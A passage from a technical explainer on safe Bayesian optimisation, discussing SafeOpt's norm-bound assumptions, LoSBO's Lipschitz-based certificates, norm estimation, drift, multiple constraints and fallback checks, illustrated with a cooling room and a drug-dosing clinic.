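Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) found in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that every implementation of SafeOpt they knew of replaced this calculation with a fixed number of standard deviations, such as two, three or four. To measure the consequences, they generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10 and ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on each, with 20 measurements per run. The safety limit was a minimum value for the same function the learner was trying to maximise.

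| Method | Runs with a violation | Runs with a violation, worst function | Runs that never began exploring | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, two standard deviations | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, norm bound 2.5 (too low) | 0.859% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, norm bound 10 (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, norm bound 20 (too high) | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |
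| LoSBO | 0% | 0% | 0.018% | 90.90% |

Final performance measures how far the learner closed the gap between the safety floor and the best possible value. The researchers designed LoSBO to replace SafeOpt.

The averages make the incorrect settings look safer than they are. The researchers allowed a 1% chance of failure, and with a norm bound of 2.5 the average violation rate was just below that. But the guarantee should hold for each function, and an operator deals with only one. On the worst function, the rate was more than 13 times the permitted level.

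The correct bound led to no violations in a million runs, but in 30% of them the learner never began exploring, which helps explain why people use narrower error bars. In these tests the best action was also the safest, so optimisation drew the learner away from the limit. Violation rates could therefore be higher in problems like the cooling room.

A correct norm bound does not help if the kernel is wrong. The researchers also tried a kernel whose length scale, the distance over which values stay strongly correlated, was four times too long. SafeOpt then broke the limit even with the correct norm. The paper gives a violation rate of 12.57% over all runs but only 9.43% for the worst function. These figures can't both be right, since the worst function's violation rate can't be lower than the average.

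### Estimating the norm from data

A safe value for B is hard to choose because engineers have no established way to derive it from what they know about a system. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) concludes that SafeOpt with any fixed guess for B has no formal safety guarantee in practice.

Estimates of the function's norm from data alone tend to be too low. Many functions pass through any finite set of measurements, and the usual estimate is the smallest norm among them. The true function also passes through those points, so its norm is at least as large.

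*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) corrects for this by generating 1,000 random functions that fit the measurements so far. With the paper's settings, the norm estimate is roughly the 92nd percentile of these functions' norms, or a neural network's prediction if that is higher. As data accumulate, the random functions come to resemble the true function and the estimate becomes tighter.

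In a test on 200 functions, the method underestimated the norm for two of them, or 1%, when up to 10% was permitted. In another simulation, the true norm was 5. SafeOpt broke the limit with a bound of 1, and with a bound of 25 it was too cautious to find the best action in the time available. The new method found the best action without a violation. It also tuned the controller of a real pendulum in 30 safe experiments.

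The guarantee assumes that the true function's norm comes from the same distribution as the norms of the random functions. The paper acknowledges that this requires being able to sample from the distribution that real functions come from, which nobody can do. The 200 test functions were generated randomly in a similar way, so their low failure rate is weak evidence about a real machine whose response has, for example, one sharp bend outside the region measured so far.

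*Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler, 2026) assumes less about the function but needs far better data. The method measures the function on finer and finer grids, tracks how fast the estimated norm rises, and extrapolates to the value it would reach with unlimited data. One version aims for an upper bound, and the paper reports that it succeeded in every test where the true norm was known. However, the paper's table shows one exception in 16 cases, where the estimate was 4.49873 and the true norm was 4.49880.

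An error that small would rarely matter. The greater difficulty is that the method needs noise-free measurements over the whole range, including the unsafe part. The tests used up to 513 points in one dimension and 6,561 in two. A simulator can provide such data, but a safe first phase on real equipment can't.

### Using a limit on the rate of change instead

LoSBO (Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization) does without the norm. It certifies an action if

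measured cost at a nearby safe action + E + L × distance ≤ limit,

where E is the largest possible measurement error and L is the same Lipschitz constant that StageOpt uses. In the cooling room, with L at 0.2 degrees per point as before and E at 1 degree, a reading of 24 °C at 20 points certifies settings up to 30 points. If E and L are correct, every certified action is safe, with no probability of error. The Gaussian process only helps to choose which certified action to try next, so a poor model can waste experiments but can't cause a violation.

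In the tests, Fiedler and colleagues set LoSBO's bound on the rate of change, L, 10% above the value computed from the true function, and its noise bound at twice the true one. Its perfect safety record therefore doesn't show how often a realistic guess would be too low. Normally distributed noise has no largest value, so with such noise the safety guarantee again holds only with some probability. LoSBO's advantage is that engineers can judge its assumptions. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, suggest deriving L from physical knowledge or a detailed simulation. Estimating L from experiments on the real system is risky, because those experiments have to be safe before L is known.

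### An overstated baseline margin

Some learners use the baseline's margin to offset riskier trials. If the margin is smaller than the operator claims, these trials can break the limit before the learner has certified anything new.

Suppose an operator tells S-OPS that the baseline costs 0.8, but its true cost is 0.9. The limit is 1 and a trial policy might cost as much as 1.5. S-OPS plays the baseline with probability 5/7 and the trial policy otherwise. If the trial policy does cost 1.5, the expected cost is

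5/7 × 0.9 + 2/7 × 1.5 ≈ 1.07,

which is 7% over the limit. The excess shrinks as S-OPS learns more about the trial policy and relies less on the baseline. In MA-OPS, the same mistake can also end the search for a better baseline too early, because the stopping rule relies on the claimed margin. An upper bound on the baseline's cost from independent logs prevents both problems, apart from its stated chance of error.

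### A safe set that moves after the first phase

A certificate describes the system as it was when the learner collected the data, but filters clog, batteries age and a clinic's patients change. The clinic's certified dose of 0.984 stays safe only if the toxicity slope rises by less than 1.6%. The dose of 0.833 that the clinic could have certified after 100 patients would allow a rise of 20%. A longer first phase therefore leaves less room for drift, because the learner certifies actions closer to the safety limit.

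Continuous updating adapts slowly to a change if the learner gives old and new data equal weight. Suppose the clinic has treated 100,000 patients near the limit when the slope jumps from 1 to 1.1. After another 10,000 patients, the estimated slope is only about 1.009, and average toxicity is nearly 9% above the limit.

The clinic could instead use only its latest 2,500 patients. An allowance of two standard errors is then 0.02, so the clinic gives up about 2% of the benefit as long as it operates, and regret grows in proportion to T. Even with this allowance, after a sudden 10% jump, about 2,000 patients would receive too much before the estimate caught up.

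StageOpt and SafeOpt also have a problem with drift. Their cost intervals never widen, and they never withdraw a certificate. This is valid for a fixed function, but if the function changes, an action that has become unsafe stays certified. LoSBO's certified set never shrinks either. If a new interval does not overlap the old ones, either the system has changed or the error bars were wrong, and the operator should stop the run.

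### Many limits at once

A system may have limits on temperature, humidity, vibration and many other quantities. If the learner certifies each of 20 limits with 97.7% confidence and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one certificate is false is

1 − 0.977²⁰ ≈ 37%.

If the noise is also twice the assumed size, the chance is 97%.

As in SO-PGD, the learner can correct for this by dividing the permitted error probability by the number of limits. To keep the total at 2.3%, each of the 20 certificates needs an allowance of about 3.05 standard errors instead of two. The correction works even if the errors are related, although it may then be more cautious than necessary. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) extends SafeOpt to several limits, and its safety guarantee covers all of them in every round.

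A false certificate doesn't always cause harm. An error about the humidity limit doesn't matter if the best setting is far from that limit. But an error that makes a region look safe can also lead the learner to choose it. Suppose 20 untested drugs are all slightly unsafe and all more effective than any safe one. Each has a 2.3% chance of a false certificate, so the chance that at least one passes is again 37%. Optimisation then selects a drug that passed, because it has a higher expected benefit than any safe drug.

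### Errors that nobody can repair

*Learning When Not to Learn* finds that most proofs of zero violation rely on bounded harm and known slack, and the mixing rule needs both. The learner's chance of exploring in its first episode is d/(H − c₀), where H is now the worst possible cost. With a baseline cost of 0.8 and a limit of 1, this chance is one in six if H is 2, and about one in 5,000 if H is 1,000. The chance is zero if the harm has no bound or the baseline has no slack.

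The paper therefore studies a learner that makes neither assumption but can always abstain. In each round, the learner sees a new case and either follows an existing policy or abstains, which earns zero. Following the policy earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The learner knows that the policy does well on one familiar case, and that the reward can change by at most L per unit of distance from that case.

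Suppose every new case is at a distance T from the familiar one, where T is also the number of rounds. The policy might earn 1 each time or lose LT − 1 each time, and the learner can't tell which without trying it. One trial could lose LT − 1, while always abstaining could miss a total gain of T. No algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret here, and the paper concludes that the learner should always abstain. Regret alone doesn't justify this conclusion when L = 1, because the two worst cases are then almost equal. The argument for abstaining is strong when L is large, or when a single enormous loss, such as a fatal crash, is worse than many small missed gains.

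The paper proves that any learner that always acts in the first round can have infinite expected regret if extreme cases are common enough to make the average distance infinite.

When most cases are closer to the familiar one, the learner can do better than always abstaining. The paper's algorithm abstains on any case further than about log T from the familiar one, which is 14 for a million rounds. It divides the closer cases into small cells and follows the policy in each cell until the data show that the policy does harm there. This limits the size of each loss but does not prevent losses, so the algorithm suits financial losses better than injuries. For cases described by two numbers, the regret bound is of order T^(3/4)(log T)³, or about 83 million for a million rounds. Always abstaining would lose at most a million, so the bound is useful only for much longer runs.

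Abstaining also has to be safe. A clinic can withhold an experimental drug, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air. For such a system, abstaining means switching to a controller that is safe from the current state.

### Checks before the second phase

The operator can test the error bars by setting aside some first-phase readings and predicting them from the rest. If the model is right and the noise is roughly normal, about 4.6% of the held-out readings should fall more than two standard deviations from the prediction. If the noise is twice the assumed size, about 32% will. If the operator holds out 30 readings and rejects the error bars when five or more fall that far out, correct error bars will be rejected about 1% of the time and doubled noise will go undetected about 2% of the time. The test is much less likely to detect rare, very large errors.

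Leaving out randomly chosen readings mostly tests predictions close to other measurements, while the certificate may depend on predictions further away. In another experiment by Fiedler and colleagues, the measurements covered only a quarter of the range of interest. Error bars of two standard deviations then missed the true function somewhere in that range in 27% of data sets, and far more often for some functions than for others. A harder test is to leave out a whole block of readings at the edge. In the cooling room, the engineers could fit the model to settings from 0 to 15 points and check its predictions from 15 to 25. In a simulator, they could run the same test on settings that would be unsafe in the real room.

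Tightening the limit gives some protection against errors that these tests miss. If the clinic thinks the noise could be up to twice its estimate, it can use four standard errors instead of two. This lowers the certified dose from 0.984 to 0.969 and reduces the benefit over the rest of the run by about 15,000 units, but the chance of a false certificate stays at 2.3% even if the noise is twice the estimate.

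If each individual outcome matters, the limit also needs to allow for the noise in that outcome. Dragazis and Pacchiano compared their algorithm with one that limits only the expected cost. Their algorithm exceeded the threshold in 0.02% of rounds, while the expected-cost version exceeded it in 13% to 24%, depending on how strict the threshold was. In about half the simulated rounds, the best dose was zero because treatment would have been harmful, so the violation rate among patients who needed treatment was roughly twice the overall rate.

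### Checks during the second phase

A fallback trigger returns the system to the baseline when costs look too high. It can't respond to every high reading, because nearly half the clinic's patients would have a reading above 1 even at a correctly certified dose. Fiedler and colleagues recommend doubling the noise bound E in LoSBO when a false alarm has serious consequences, such as an emergency stop. Every certified action then lies far enough inside the limit that even the largest possible error can't push a reading over it.

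Where that is too cautious, the trigger can use the average cost since the second phase began. Suppose the clinic checks after every patient and returns to the baseline if the average is more than five standard errors above the limit. With noise of 0.5, it would detect an excess of 0.1 after about 625 patients and an excess of 0.01 after about 62,500. The 0.8% excess that was typical when the noise was twice its assumed size would take over 350,000 patients to detect, even if the clinic had since learned the true noise level. The trigger can therefore stop a serious error early, but it is too slow to correct for a certificate that is slightly false.

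When harm is irreversible, the trigger has to act on predicted cost, as SOOPER's does. Monitoring is even harder when nobody can observe the true cost. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) studies the limits that arise when the learner has only an estimate of the safety value. If the certificate and the trigger rely on the same faulty estimate, the trigger won't reveal the mistake.

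If engineers can limit how fast a system might drift, they can give each certificate an expiry date and re-certify before it passes. Suppose the toxicity slope can rise by at most 0.01 for every 100,000 patients. Even if the clinic's original estimate was exactly right, drift could use up its allowance after about 160,000 patients, with more than 800,000 still to treat. Before then, the clinic should return to a dose that is still safe, collect new data and calculate a new certificate that leaves out the outdated measurements.

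The engineers also need to recheck the baseline, since a change in the system can remove its margin. If summer heat raises the cooling room's temperature by six degrees at every fan speed, full speed no longer keeps it below 27 °C. The engineers then need another source of cooling or a lower server load before they can restart the procedure.
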